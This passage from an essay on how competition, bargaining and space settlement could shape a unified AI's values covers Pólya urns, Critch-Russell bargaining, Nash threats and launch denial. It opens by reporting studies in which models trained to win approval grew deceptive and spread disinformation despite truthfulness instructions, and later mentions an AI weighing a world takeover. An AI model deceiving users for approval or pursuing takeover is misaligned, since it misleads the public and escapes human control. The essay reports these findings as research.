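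El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. Votes rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation in the campaigns by 22.3 per cent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent while disinformation nearly tripled. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Real customers might notice the deception and go elsewhere, which a short simulation could miss. The pattern nevertheless fits Hendrycks' point that appearing useful can work as well as being useful.

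In the largest of these experiments, group size seemed to matter. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three dilemmas: paying into a fund that benefited everyone, contributing towards avoiding a shared disaster, and holding back from using up a common resource. The experiment then simulated users who saw how well others' agents were doing and copied the successful ones. In large groups, selfish agents took over in all three dilemmas and everyone ended up worse off. In groups of four, cooperation partly survived in the fund and common-resource dilemmas, but not in the shared-disaster one. Chance makes small groups differ more from one another, so a cooperative group can stand out and attract imitators. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and motives other than payoff,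 all of which might slow the spread of selfish agents.

If these results carried over to states or companies, a handful of large powers might preserve cooperation better than a vast population of small ones. The rules they compete under may matter even more. In *CoopEval* (2026), every modern model tested defected throughout the plain dilemmas, regardless of its size or whether it reasoned before answering. The researchers then added mechanisms that should, according to game theory, make cooperation advantageous. Some worked much better than others, but with them in place, selection for success increased cooperation. The researchers imposed these mechanisms, whereas rival powers would have to agree on them and enforce them on one another.

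## How the plural period shapes what a unified AI wants

Competition may decide which values still have power behind them when many powers become one, but how much each value then counts is a separate matter. The unified AI might give the aims of a group with a third of the world's resources a third of the weight, all of it or none, depending on how the powers united and on what had happened to them beforehand, much of which could be luck.

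### The Pólya urn

In probability theory, the Pólya urn, named after George Pólya, is a simple model of luck with permanent effects. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this for ever. If the first ball is blue, the urn then holds two blue balls and one red, so the chance of drawing blue next rises from a half to two-thirds. After thousands of draws, the share of blue balls hardly changes. It might settle at 80 per cent or at 23 per cent, and according to the economics article *History Matters*, every final proportion is equally likely.

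Early draws largely decide where the share settles. At any moment, the best forecast of the final share is the current share. The first draw moves this forecast by 17 percentage points, from 50 per cent to either 67 or 33. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, a draw moves it by only half a point, and once it holds 500 of each, by a twentieth of a point. In his Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. The urn's share also settles, but the first few draws already give an observer some idea of its final value.

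The economist Brian Arthur learned of the urn in 1981, while studying how one technology beats another. A popular design tends to improve as people gain experience with it, so a design that gets ahead by chance may stay ahead. Arthur argued in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that small events do not always average out and can determine market shares. But Arthur (1994) recalls in *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* that the urn was too narrow for his purposes. In the urn, the chance of adding a ball of some colour always equals that colour's current share. Arthur wanted a version where the chance could depend on the share in any way, and he worked one out with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski. The shares in such a process tend to settle at a point where the chance and the share are equal.

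This general version is more useful for thinking about power. Suppose a colour with 60 per cent of the balls has a 69 per cent chance of gaining the next ball, because being ahead helps it grow. If the advantage persists, one colour ends up with nearly everything, and early luck mostly decides which. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) describes this as typical of self-reinforcing systems.

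Suppose instead that a leading colour gets less than its share of new balls, as a leading state might if weaker ones combined against it. The shares then drift back towards equality, however they began. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) describes an urn in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, and the mix always settles at half and half. Another urn in the paper is weighted so heavily towards brown balls that they eventually make up almost all of its contents, whatever happens early on. A value that helped its holders grow much faster than everyone else might come to dominate in the same way, and early accidents would affect only how long it took.

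The Pólya urn is an imperfect analogy for power and values in several ways, including how it treats order. Drawing three reds and then a blue leaves the same balls in the urn as drawing a blue and then three reds, so Page does not count it as strictly path-dependent. In politics, order can matter a great deal. People who vote themselves a share in AI companies before losing their jobs still have an income and something to bargain with. If they lose their jobs and influence first, the vote may come too late.

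No colour in the urn ever loses balls, so the urn also can't represent a power losing a war. The balls never change colour either, though people and AI systems may change their values while they hold power. And because two colours never combine into a third, the urn can illustrate how shares of power settle but not how powers merge.

### Conquest and merger

If one power conquers the rest, the union has the winner's aims, so a tiny difference in strength can completely change what the union wants. Suppose A has 51 per cent of the world's strength, B has 49 per cent, and the stronger side always wins. The union then pursues only A's values. It would have pursued only B's if one early accident had gone the other way and left B with the 51 per cent.

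A merger on the same day would probably give each side's values about half the weight, and the accident would have shifted the balance only slightly. Merging makes the unified AI's aims less sensitive to any one small accident, but the combined effect of many accidents, large and small, remains. Merging also requires the parties to agree on how a single AI should serve more than one set of goals.

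### Adding up goals

The standard answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published a theorem on the subject in 1955. Each party puts a number on how good every possible outcome would be by its own standards. The AI multiplies each party's number by a weight and chooses whatever gives the highest total:

*w*_A × (value to A) + *w*_B × (value to B)

A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for another. Under Harsanyi's theorem, if all the parties have the same beliefs about what each plan would lead to, a Pareto-optimal plan maximises a sum of the parties' utilities with fixed weights.

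The weights can matter in sudden jumps. Suppose the AI has to choose one of three plans.

| Plan | Value to A | Value to B | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's favourite | 10 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B's favourite | 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

When A's weight is 0.6, the AI picks the compromise. Above 0.7, it picks A's favourite plan. At 0.8, for example, B gets nothing it wants despite having a weight of 0.2, so a party's weight can differ from its share of the results. Weights also mean little until the parties have agreed on a scale, because B could double its influence by doubling all its numbers.

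Weights alone may not determine the deal either. If A and B are dividing land that each values in proportion to its area, giving all of it to whoever has the larger weight produces the highest weighted total. If the weights are equal, every split produces the same total, so the weights don't favor any of them. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, lists this as a limitation of the approach. He also points out that Pareto optimality is a very weak requirement. A plan that serves only A is Pareto-optimal, even though B would never agree to it.

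### Deals between parties who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result depends on shared beliefs, and powers that have spent decades apart may not share them. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell examine what happens when beliefs differ. They have in mind companies or nations that might build one AI together instead of racing to build two.

Their example is a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects

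0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

and so does Bob. Both prefer this arrangement, which is really a bet. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights could give both of them an expected 27.

In an efficient deal, the robot has to update each party's weight as it learns, multiplying it by the probability that the party gave to what the robot then observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives a probability of 0.9 to the cake being red while Bob gives 0.1. If the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, so she gets all the cake. The robot also uses each party's own beliefs to judge which actions would serve that party.

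Small differences in foresight can add up. Suppose that A and B begin with equal weights and face 20 uncertain events, each with two possible outcomes. For each event, A gives one outcome a 60 per cent chance, while B gives both outcomes 50 per cent. If A's favoured outcome happens 14 times, A's weight rises to about 77 per cent. The union's aims can therefore keep changing after the parties sign the merger, because the weights keep moving until the parties make the same predictions.

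Critch admits that this is a little counterintuitive, because a party gains influence over what the AI values by being right about the facts. Suppose a religious power that is 90 per cent sure the world will end by a certain date forms a union with a secular power that puts the chance at 1 per cent. If they start with equal weights and the world doesn't end by that date, the religious power's weight falls to about 9 per cent, even though its failed prophecy is little evidence about whether its ideas on charity or family life were any good. Still, the religious power thought the deal was excellent when it signed.

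The theorem assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree. If B knows that A has seen evidence B hasn't, B ought to change its mind instead of betting. Critch suggests that one party might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, suggests that investors with superintelligent advisers might disagree less often about what will happen. If the same is true of governments, they will have little left to bet on by the time they merge. The losers of any remaining bets would also have reason to break the deal, unless an AI enforced it.

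### What each side would get without a deal

Every set of weights gives an efficient deal, so efficiency alone doesn't determine which deal the parties reach. That depends heavily on each side's fallback, which is what it would get if the talks failed. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that a fair bargain maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks.

Suppose that A and B could have a total of 1 between them in peace, and that each values its share in proportion to its size. War would leave A with 0.6 and B with 0.3, and destroy the remaining 0.1. If A's share in the deal is *a*, then B's is 1 − *a*, and Nash's rule maximises

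(*a* − 0.6) × (1 − *a* − 0.3).

The answer is *a* = 0.65, which leaves 0.35 for B. Each side gets what it would have had after a war, plus half of what the war would have destroyed.

If a fire had closed B's largest chip factory ten years earlier and A had pulled ahead, war would now leave A with 0.8 and B with 0.1. The same rule would then give A 0.85 and B 0.15. The bargaining would be as fair as before and B's values would be the same, but those values would get less than half the share of the future they would have had without the fire.

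When both sides value resources in proportion, the rule has a short form:

A's share = (1 + A's fallback − B's fallback) / 2

The more destructive a war would be, the more equal the deal. Suppose A would always end a war with twice as much as B. If war would destroy a tenth of everything, A gets 0.65 in the deal. If it would destroy seven-tenths, war would leave A with only 0.2 and B with 0.1, and A gets 0.55 in the deal. So terrible weapons, provided nobody uses them, could reduce how much earlier accidents affect the final settlement.

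The formula also gives both sides a reason to exaggerate how well they would do in a war. If B convinces A that B would do one unit better than it really would, B gains half a unit in the deal. Critch notes this incentive and leaves it for future work. It might disappear if AI systems could inspect each other's forces.

A side's attitude to risk also affects its share. MacAskill told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2026 to imagine an AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking over a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars. If the AI valued every dollar equally, it would want at least $500 trillion to give up the attempt. An AI whose satisfaction grew with the logarithm of its wealth, and that would have $1 million if the attempt failed, would accept about $32 billion. Powers that are easy to satisfy therefore get much less. If competition had already favoured agents that never stop wanting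 to grow, those agents would probably also demand the most when bargaining.

The date of the bargain matters for a similar reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in their Forethought essay that many people today would get most of what they want from a fairly modest amount of wealth. Once they have it, they may value each further unit of wealth as much as the last, so a modest amount more would no longer go far toward satisfying them. The same people using the same rule could therefore reach a more generous compromise now than in fifty years.

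### Threats

A can improve its share by raising its own fallback or by lowering B's. In the original example, suppose A commits to fighting a longer war that would leave A with 0.5 and B with 0.1. This war would be worse for both than the one that left them with 0.6 and 0.3. Yet if B believes the commitment, the rule gives A 0.7 instead of 0.65.

Threats against things a party cares about can be even more effective. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources for purposes he thinks worthless. Suppose Bob values getting nothing at 0, getting everything at 1, and the threat being carried out at −0.5. If carrying it out would leave Alice with 0.5, Nash's rule gives her everything. A group that cares deeply about suffering could lose its whole share this way.

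MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about threats more than most other features of bargaining. Those with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat. If suffering is worse than happiness is good, spending a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. They think a legal system against threats might not be stable, or even acceptable to everyone.

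A power's record before the negotiations can help discourage extortion. If it has refused for decades to give in to extortionists, others have little reason to try, but giving in once may bring demands from everyone. A reputation for refusing would be very hard to build in the last week before a merger.

### Who takes part, and in what order

A bargain reflects the interests of only those who could refuse it or whom a negotiator cares about. Animals, future generations and people whose work nobody needs cannot refuse, so they depend on the negotiators' concern for them.

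The number of negotiators therefore matters. If one person in a hundred holds some valuable moral view, a random sample of ten negotiators has a less than 10 per cent chance of including someone who holds it. A random sample of 1,000 is almost certain to include one. But rulers are not a random sample. MacAskill reminded Wiblin that the leaders of authoritarian countries have included Stalin, Hitler and Mao.

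A small group that takes part in the bargaining can do surprisingly well through trade. Forethought compares it to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny part of the world's wealth, but he can get most of the coins because hardly anyone else wants them as much. A minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could likewise offer the majority something in return for treating them well, if good treatment took few resources. Sometimes the same resources can serve different aims. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. But two groups that want the whole world to worship different gods have little to trade. And a majority that decides everything by vote could ban what a minority values.

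The order in which powers join can matter as much as their strength. Suppose three equal powers, A, B and C, could have a total of 1 if they all united, but only 0.2 each if none did. If they bargain all at once, each gets a third. But if A and B merge first, they could beat C in a war that would leave the pair with 0.7 and C with 0.1. When the pair then bargains with C, it gets 0.8 and C gets 0.2. A and B end up with 0.4 each, twice as much as C, though all three started equally strong.

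A party can also gain by joining last. If C could sabotage any union that left it out, the other two might have only 0.4 between them without C, and C would have 0.2. In that case, C would get 0.4 of the final deal and the others 0.3 each. The early members do better when the union can manage without the latecomer. Critch says his results extend to any number of parties, who can join one after another in any order, but he leaves open how they would bargain over the weights.

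Latecomers also have to accept rules they did not write. A country that joins the European Union must adopt the body of law that earlier members agreed on. A power that joined a unified AI late might find the AI's charter, definitions and list of protected interests already complete.

### Terms that members can accept

Voluntary union favours broad and tolerant aims because the union has to attract members. An AI that conquered the others could impose a goal as narrow as making paperclips, but it could not persuade many of them to merge with it on those terms. A union that lets each member pursue its own ends under a few common rules has something to offer almost everyone.

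How much this protects anyone depends on what they would get without an agreement. In the history with the factory fire, B accepts 0.15 because war would leave it with 0.1. If B expected to lose everything, it might accept almost nothing. And a tolerant union has to tolerate only those it wants as members.

### Habits and institutions that outlive their makers

Pressure during the plural period can change what the parties want before they negotiate. Mormons once practised polygamy as a religious principle. Under heavy pressure from the United States government, their church's president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against it, and most Mormons today disapprove of the practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this case in their Forethought essay to show that outward conformity often becomes sincere belief. If a strong power spent fifty years pressing its neighbours to respect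 some rule, the neighbours might bring that rule to the merger as a value of their own.

Institutions can preserve the effects of old bargains for much longer. If AI ends up enforcing the American founders' principles, as MacAskill thinks possible, it could preserve the accidents of their negotiations too. In 1787 the small states refused to join a union in which the large states would always outvote them, so the Constitution gave every state two senators. Wyoming still has as many senators as California, which has more than sixty times as many people, and the Constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The small states' option of staying out in 1787 therefore still affects American law, and a world charter modelled on the Constitution might prolong that effect for far longer.

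A union could inherit procedures for making decisions rather than a fixed set of aims. MacAskill told Wiblin that the Constitutional Convention is a good model for the future because it fixed a way of making decisions, which left room for experiment, instead of a particular outcome. He hopes people will aim for a similar halfway stage, which he calls "viatopia", from which society could work out what a really good future would be. A union could correct a bad bargain if it began with such procedures, but not if it began with a finished list of goals.

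The unified AI might also inherit traits from earlier AI systems. In the same interview, MacAskill said that a handful of AI companies currently decide their systems' character, and that these decisions may set precedents for superintelligence. If developers reuse the same training methods and written principles in each new generation, a choice made to please customers in 2026 could still affect how a world government treats its citizens.

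### Whether reflection would wash history out

All these effects would matter much less if careful thought led most people and AI systems to the same values. A union that began with A's aims and one that began with B's would then end up wanting the same thing. The Pólya urn would be the wrong model, and the urn that always returns to half and half would be a better one.

The ergodic theorem, which Page points to, gives this view some mathematical support. It applies to a process with a limited number of states and unchanging rules for moving between them. If the process can get from any state to any other, the share of time it spends in each one in the long run does not depend on where it began. Suppose a union has one of two sets of values, and each century there is a 1 per cent chance that it switches to the other. If it starts with A's values, it has a 91 per cent chance of holding them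 after 1,000 years, 57 per cent after 10,000 and almost exactly 50 per cent after 50,000, when the starting point makes almost no difference. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to show that the rules change, that there are too many possible states, or that some states have no way out, as with an AI-enforced constitution that nobody could amend.

The theorem does not show that the union would reach good values, or that it would ever stop changing. People who expect convergence usually make a stronger claim, that many moral disagreements come from factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which superintelligent advisers could correct. People already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom. Over the past few centuries, many societies have also turned against slavery and towards democracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many people who read drafts of their Forethought essay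 thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of getting things right after enough reflection.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are not persuaded. People agree about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal, and that agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both. Someone who wants the most pleasure possible and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied would both cure diseases first. With unlimited technology, the first might fill the world with minds in constant bliss that want almost nothing, which the second would consider a waste. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together are still close after each walks ten metres, whatever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart.

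Their main argument applies whether or not there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there are, they may be so strange that people would not be moved to act on them, or would prefer not to learn them. If there are none, each person's conclusions depend on where they start and how they choose to reflect. Even if two people both ended up wanting the most happiness, nothing would force them to agree on which of a vast number of possible experiences were happiest. This is a strong argument against expecting complete agreement, but a weaker one against expecting partial agreement, which might be enough to remove many of the differences between one history and another.

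People may also decline to reflect. They often choose advisers who share their outlook and ask only how to get what they already want. History would then matter even if reflection led everyone to the same conclusions, because it would determine whether those in power reflected at all. MacAskill told Wiblin that a person with total power is less likely to reflect well, since people tend to examine their values when they have to deal with others. A union formed by conquest might therefore keep its founder's initial opinions, while the members of a union formed by merger might continue to debate theirs.

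Defenders of convergence have to show that very different minds, including AI systems as well as people, would reach similar conclusions. They must also show that those with power would want to follow the argument and act on it, and that they would do so before anyone made the union's aims permanent. If a charter forbids reconsideration in its first year, nothing its authors might have concluded later can change those aims.

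Those who think history has a permanent effect have to explain why the powers' disagreements on the day they unite would survive better information and long reflection, or why that reflection would not happen. They have to show that the union's members would not later renegotiate the original weights. The differences also have to affect the result, and whether they do depends on what the parties want. If B would be fully content with 5 per cent of the world's resources, the factory fire that cut its share from 0.35 to 0.15 would have made no difference to it. If B wanted as much as possible of something nobody else valued, the fire would have cut what it could have had by more than half.

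## Whether settling space fixes the division of power

Settling space could make the division of power permanent, whether one actor rules or many do. On Earth, a power that does badly in a war or a bargain can hope to win back its share later. But if one actor took most of the solar system, nothing left on Earth would be large enough to challenge it. If many actors each settled some stars, and stars proved very hard to conquer, nobody could ever unite them by force.

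### New resources and old shares

The Earth catches less than a billionth of the light the Sun gives off. In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson argues that collecting all the Sun's light could raise output about a billionfold, if raw materials didn't run out first. Waste heat also limits industry on Earth. If people used a thousand times as much energy as they do now, they would release heat equal to about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

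Davidson makes two claims about how settling space would affect the division of power. The first is that settlement preserves the shares that exist when it happens. Suppose the United States has outgrown other countries and produces 90 per cent of world output. If it takes 90 per cent of the solar system before the others catch up, their catching up on Earth will hardly matter. Even if the United States then lost everything it had on Earth, its share of all resources would fall by less than a millionth of a percentage point. This claim assumes only that owners can keep what they take.

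Davidson also claims that settling space could enlarge the leader's share, but this requires a stronger assumption. A country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to collect only about 60 per cent of the new resources, because other countries would be collecting too and would resist if they saw it taking everything. It could get 99 per cent only if the winner could take all, for example because the first to arrive could shut the others out. Davidson finds this plausible but does not try to resolve the question. He adds that the leader might reduce resistance by binding itself to respect other countries' sovereignty. Countries that wanted only safety and comfort on Earth might accept this.

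### Keeping rivals on the ground

The most obvious way to shut others out of space is to control launches, since at first everything there has to leave the Earth on a rocket. The commentary site Behind the Black reports that the American company SpaceX made 168 launches in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and carried over 70 per cent of all payload. SpaceX's much larger Starship could raise the American share of launch capacity to around 99 per cent, according to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast episode that discusses whether the United States could then "pull up the ladder".

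A leader could fill the best orbits with data centres and claim the best sites on the Moon without using force. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that this would add $49 billion to $73 billion to a rival's costs on a project of about $1 trillion, which is far too little to keep a determined state out.

The leader could also shoot down rockets as they took off, using space-based interceptors, which are satellites designed to ram a rocket while its engines are still burning. Stone and colleagues estimate that such a system would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, and $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States already plans similar interceptors for Golden Dome, its missile defence programme, at an estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing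 New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) calls the interceptors the programme's most contentious element.

A rival could try to overwhelm the interceptors by launching many rockets at once. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every ninety minutes, so at any moment most of them are too far from a given launch site to stop a rocket. If one in 100 is within reach, a leader with 1,000 interceptors can stop at most ten rockets launched together, and needs another 100 satellites to stop an eleventh. The cost estimate is based on today's fixed launch sites, so the system might be much more expensive if a rival built new ones or launched from ships.

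Rivals could also jam or hack the interceptors, damage them with ground-based lasers, or bomb the leader's launch sites. They would have a strong motive to act early, because a satellite that can destroy a rocket bound for the Moon might also destroy a nuclear missile. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) explains that the Soviet Union and then Russia invested in anti-satellite weapons to keep their nuclear deterrent credible. But if the interceptors worked, they would weaken the nuclear threats that might otherwise make the leader back down. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

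This contest has already begun in a small way. In September 2026 the secretary of the US Air Force announced that the United States has weapons in orbit, without saying what they are. *Spacepower without ownership* (Moalem, 2026) reports that no Pentagon official had publicly confirmed this before. *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) argues that strategists should prepare for a war of attrition in orbit instead of a surprise first strike. Such a war would favour the side that could keep launching replacements. That seems to be the United States, but the country depends heavily on one company, SpaceX, which carries out five of every six American launches according to Georgetown University's CSET.

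A cruder way to block launches would be to fill low orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds this much less promising, because a rocket crosses the crowded region in about eight minutes while a satellite stays there for years. Today's debris would destroy roughly one rocket in two million on its way through. Even on pessimistic assumptions about a runaway chain of collisions, about 78 per cent of rockets would survive. A leader could release enough fine debris to stop unshielded rockets, but this would wreck its own satellites too. Other countries could also shield their rockets, or attack the leader's launch sites before it had finished.

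In the judgement of Stone and colleagues, there is a 5 per cent chance that shutting rivals out of space leads to a decisive strategic advantage, an 85 per cent chance that it leads to a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still close, and a 10 per cent chance that power in space reflects power on Earth. But if owners can keep what they take, even a lead that could be closed at first becomes permanent once the leader has claimed the resources.

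### The race around the Sun

A leader might also take nearly everything without stopping anyone else from launching rockets. The forum essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers a race to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A thousandth of a full swarm would supply about 20 billion times as much power as humanity uses now. The collectors would power asteroid mining, which would provide material for more collectors, so the swarm would grow exponentially.

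In the essay's example, an actor starts a swarm for $500 million. Four years later its collectors cover eighty times their original area, so a rival that starts then has to spend $40 billion to match it. If the rival spends only $500 million and both swarms grow at the same rate, the leader's stays eighty times as large. When they run out of material or room, the leader has 80/81 of the total, or almost 99 per cent. In a race for a limited supply, the early ratio between two competitors therefore determines their final shares. The leader could also build closer to the Sun and shade its rival's collectors.

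The result depends on the rival waiting four years. At the same rate of growth, a head start of one month would leave the leader with only about 52 per cent. One commenter on the essay argues that a gap of even a year would be decisive, so nobody who had the technology would allow one. A leader might try to disguise the project as an ordinary asteroid mine, but the essay gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and even then not for long. Another commenter likens the difference between today's space industry and the one such a project needs to the difference between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Closing that gap would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which nobody could conceal.

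Davidson suggests in the comments that growth on Earth might also decide the matter before anyone builds a swarm. The essay's guess is that the long-term future is determined about 70 per cent on Earth, 30 per cent in the solar system, and almost not at all among the stars.

### The energy to reach other galaxies

Once someone had a swarm, sending probes to other stars would take little of its energy. *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, examines how a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach, and estimates that launching them would take about six hours of the Sun's output.

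A rough calculation shows why the figure is so low. Accelerating one kilogram to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second. If no energy were wasted, less than five minutes of the Sun's output could send a one-kilogram probe to each of 200 billion stars, roughly the number in the Milky Way. Humanity's present power supply would take more than 170 million years to supply the same energy. Real probes would be heavier because they would need fuel to slow down when they arrived.

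MacAskill uses this result in his Forethought essay on path dependence to argue that widespread settlement could be possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. The probes could carry an AI and tiny robots, which would build an industry at the destination and then a radio telescope to receive further instructions. The probes' owners could therefore claim the stars before deciding what to do with them.

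How soon this could happen depends mainly on how long the swarm takes to build. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated about 36 years, using material from Mercury. They assumed that each collector would take five years to make, which now looks slow for advanced robots, but they did not account for refining the material. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* calculates that an industry starting at a million tonnes and doubling every month could take Mercury apart in about four years, if it could get rid of the heat. The swarm would not have to be complete, since a thousandth of it could collect six hours' worth of the Sun's output in 250 days.

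A leader that controlled most of this energy could try to stop rivals' probes from leaving. It could do this without conquering the rivals or taking anything they had on Earth, but it might have to keep this up for thousands or even millions of years. Its claims would be safe only after its own probes had arrived and become hard to dislodge, and faster probes could overtake them on the way. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away. A probe travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light could leave 22,000 years after one travelling at 99 per cent and still get there first.

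For a star 100 light-years away, the faster probe would have to leave within about eleven months. If everyone already had the fastest probes possible, nobody could overtake, so the leader would need only enough of a head start to fortify each place before the next probe arrived. For distant galaxies, that could still be a very long time. To hold everyone else back for that long, a leader would need institutions as stable as those Finnveden and colleagues describe.

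### Attack and defence between stars

If several powers get their probes out, the division of power depends on whether each can hold the stars it reaches. MacAskill thinks widespread settlement could plausibly make defence dominance permanent. Later trades or gifts might change who owned which stars, but the distribution would still depend heavily on who started with what. He acknowledges that defence has never kept its advantage for long on Earth, where new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches. In space, that advantage would have to last until technological maturity.

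*3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that a star system with a Dyson swarm could hold off an attacker with a fifth as much energy, or perhaps a twentieth. Much of this advantage comes from distance. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and its weapons take at least another century to arrive, so it has to overcome defences that it can't see. It then waits a further century to learn whether the attack worked, and by then any survivors could have rebuilt. The defender has energy and material close at hand, and can surround its system with debris that absorbs the first shots and reveals that others are coming. To win, the attacker must also occupy the system, and the defender may have ships hidden outside it, waiting to return.

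One technical argument that attackers would have the advantage is that defenders can get very little warning. Light from a launch reaches the defender before any solid weapon does, but the faster the weapon, the shorter the warning. Over 100 light-years, the defender has 100 years' warning of a projectile travelling at half the speed of light, about one year at 99 per cent and only about five weeks at 99.9 per cent. A laser beam gives no warning. Projectiles would also be very destructive, since one kilogram at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

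A swarm can lose many collectors and keep working, but people on a planet cannot scatter. According to the essay, attackers could probably kill the humans in a system, but would be unlikely to gain much by it if AI ran the defences. It also predicts that attackers would have the advantage for perhaps the first twenty years after settlers arrive, before the settlers have built a swarm. On space nearer Earth, *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a RAND paper by McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, mentions a perception that offence is dominant.

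Even a five-to-one defensive advantage, which would let one star hold out against five similar ones, would protect small powers less than it seems to. A power with 600 stars could direct the output of ten at a neighbour with one, and keep 590 for its own defence. Allies might take decades to send help. Unless attacks require many more resources over longer distances, small powers would need either a far larger advantage or a credible threat to retaliate. A defensive advantage could therefore preserve a division among rough equals and still allow a large power to absorb small ones.

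The essay also considers dangers that no debris cloud could stop. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If one star system in a million ever caused such a disaster, about 1,000 in a billion independent systems would do so. The essay gives a probability of about 60 per cent that dangers of this kind are real and inevitable if expansion is uncoordinated. In that case, plurality among the stars would end in destruction rather than a singleton.

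Hanson expects distant colonies to act independently, so a star's first owner may lose control of it even where nobody can seize it. Defence dominance would then protect the colonists from the power that sent them as well as from everyone else.

### Dividing the stars

If first owners keep what they get, the rule for allocating stars matters a great deal. MacAskill considers three possibilities. Under a rule of finders keepers, whoever is most powerful when settlement begins gets the most. An auction favours whoever is richest at that time. The powers could also agree to divide the stars according to some principle, though MacAskill warns that they might choose a bad one.

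Present-day figures give a rough idea of how much the choice could matter:

| Rule | Rough guide to shares | United States | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First come | Payload launched | Over 70% | Under 1% |
| Auction | World output | About 25% | About 4% |
| Equal share per person | Population | About 4% | About 18% |

An auction would also favour bidders who always want more. Most people would pay very little for a galaxy they could never visit, while an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might spend everything it had. Those who didn't want galaxies could still benefit if the sellers divided the proceeds equally. If shares were negotiated instead, they would depend on who took part. Dividing space equally among countries rather than among people would favour small states over populous ones.

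The best time to agree may be before anyone knows who will be ahead. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that agreement might be most feasible on issues that are not urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system. But if MacAskill is right about how soon probes could leave, such settlement could become urgent within years of an intelligence explosion.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body, makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, and bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. It also leaves space open to all countries, so an American blockade of peaceful launches would be very hard to reconcile with the treaty.

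But the treaty has no rule for dividing resources, and it doesn't clearly settle who owns mined material. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its companies own what they extract, and the American-led Artemis Accords also accept the extraction of space resources. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* concludes that building a Dyson swarm to take power is currently "completely legal". That is probably too strong. The treaty forbids countries to appropriate celestial bodies through use or occupation, and a swarm that left no sunlight for anyone else might count as appropriation, though nobody has tested this.

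The treaty also does not ban ordinary weapons from orbit, so interceptors without nuclear warheads are allowed. *Freedom in outer space at risk*, by the peace organisation Project Ploughshares, compares the states that might own such interceptors to the naval powers that once controlled trade routes and dictated who could use the sea. The treaty has no court or police force of its own, and any member can leave with a year's notice.

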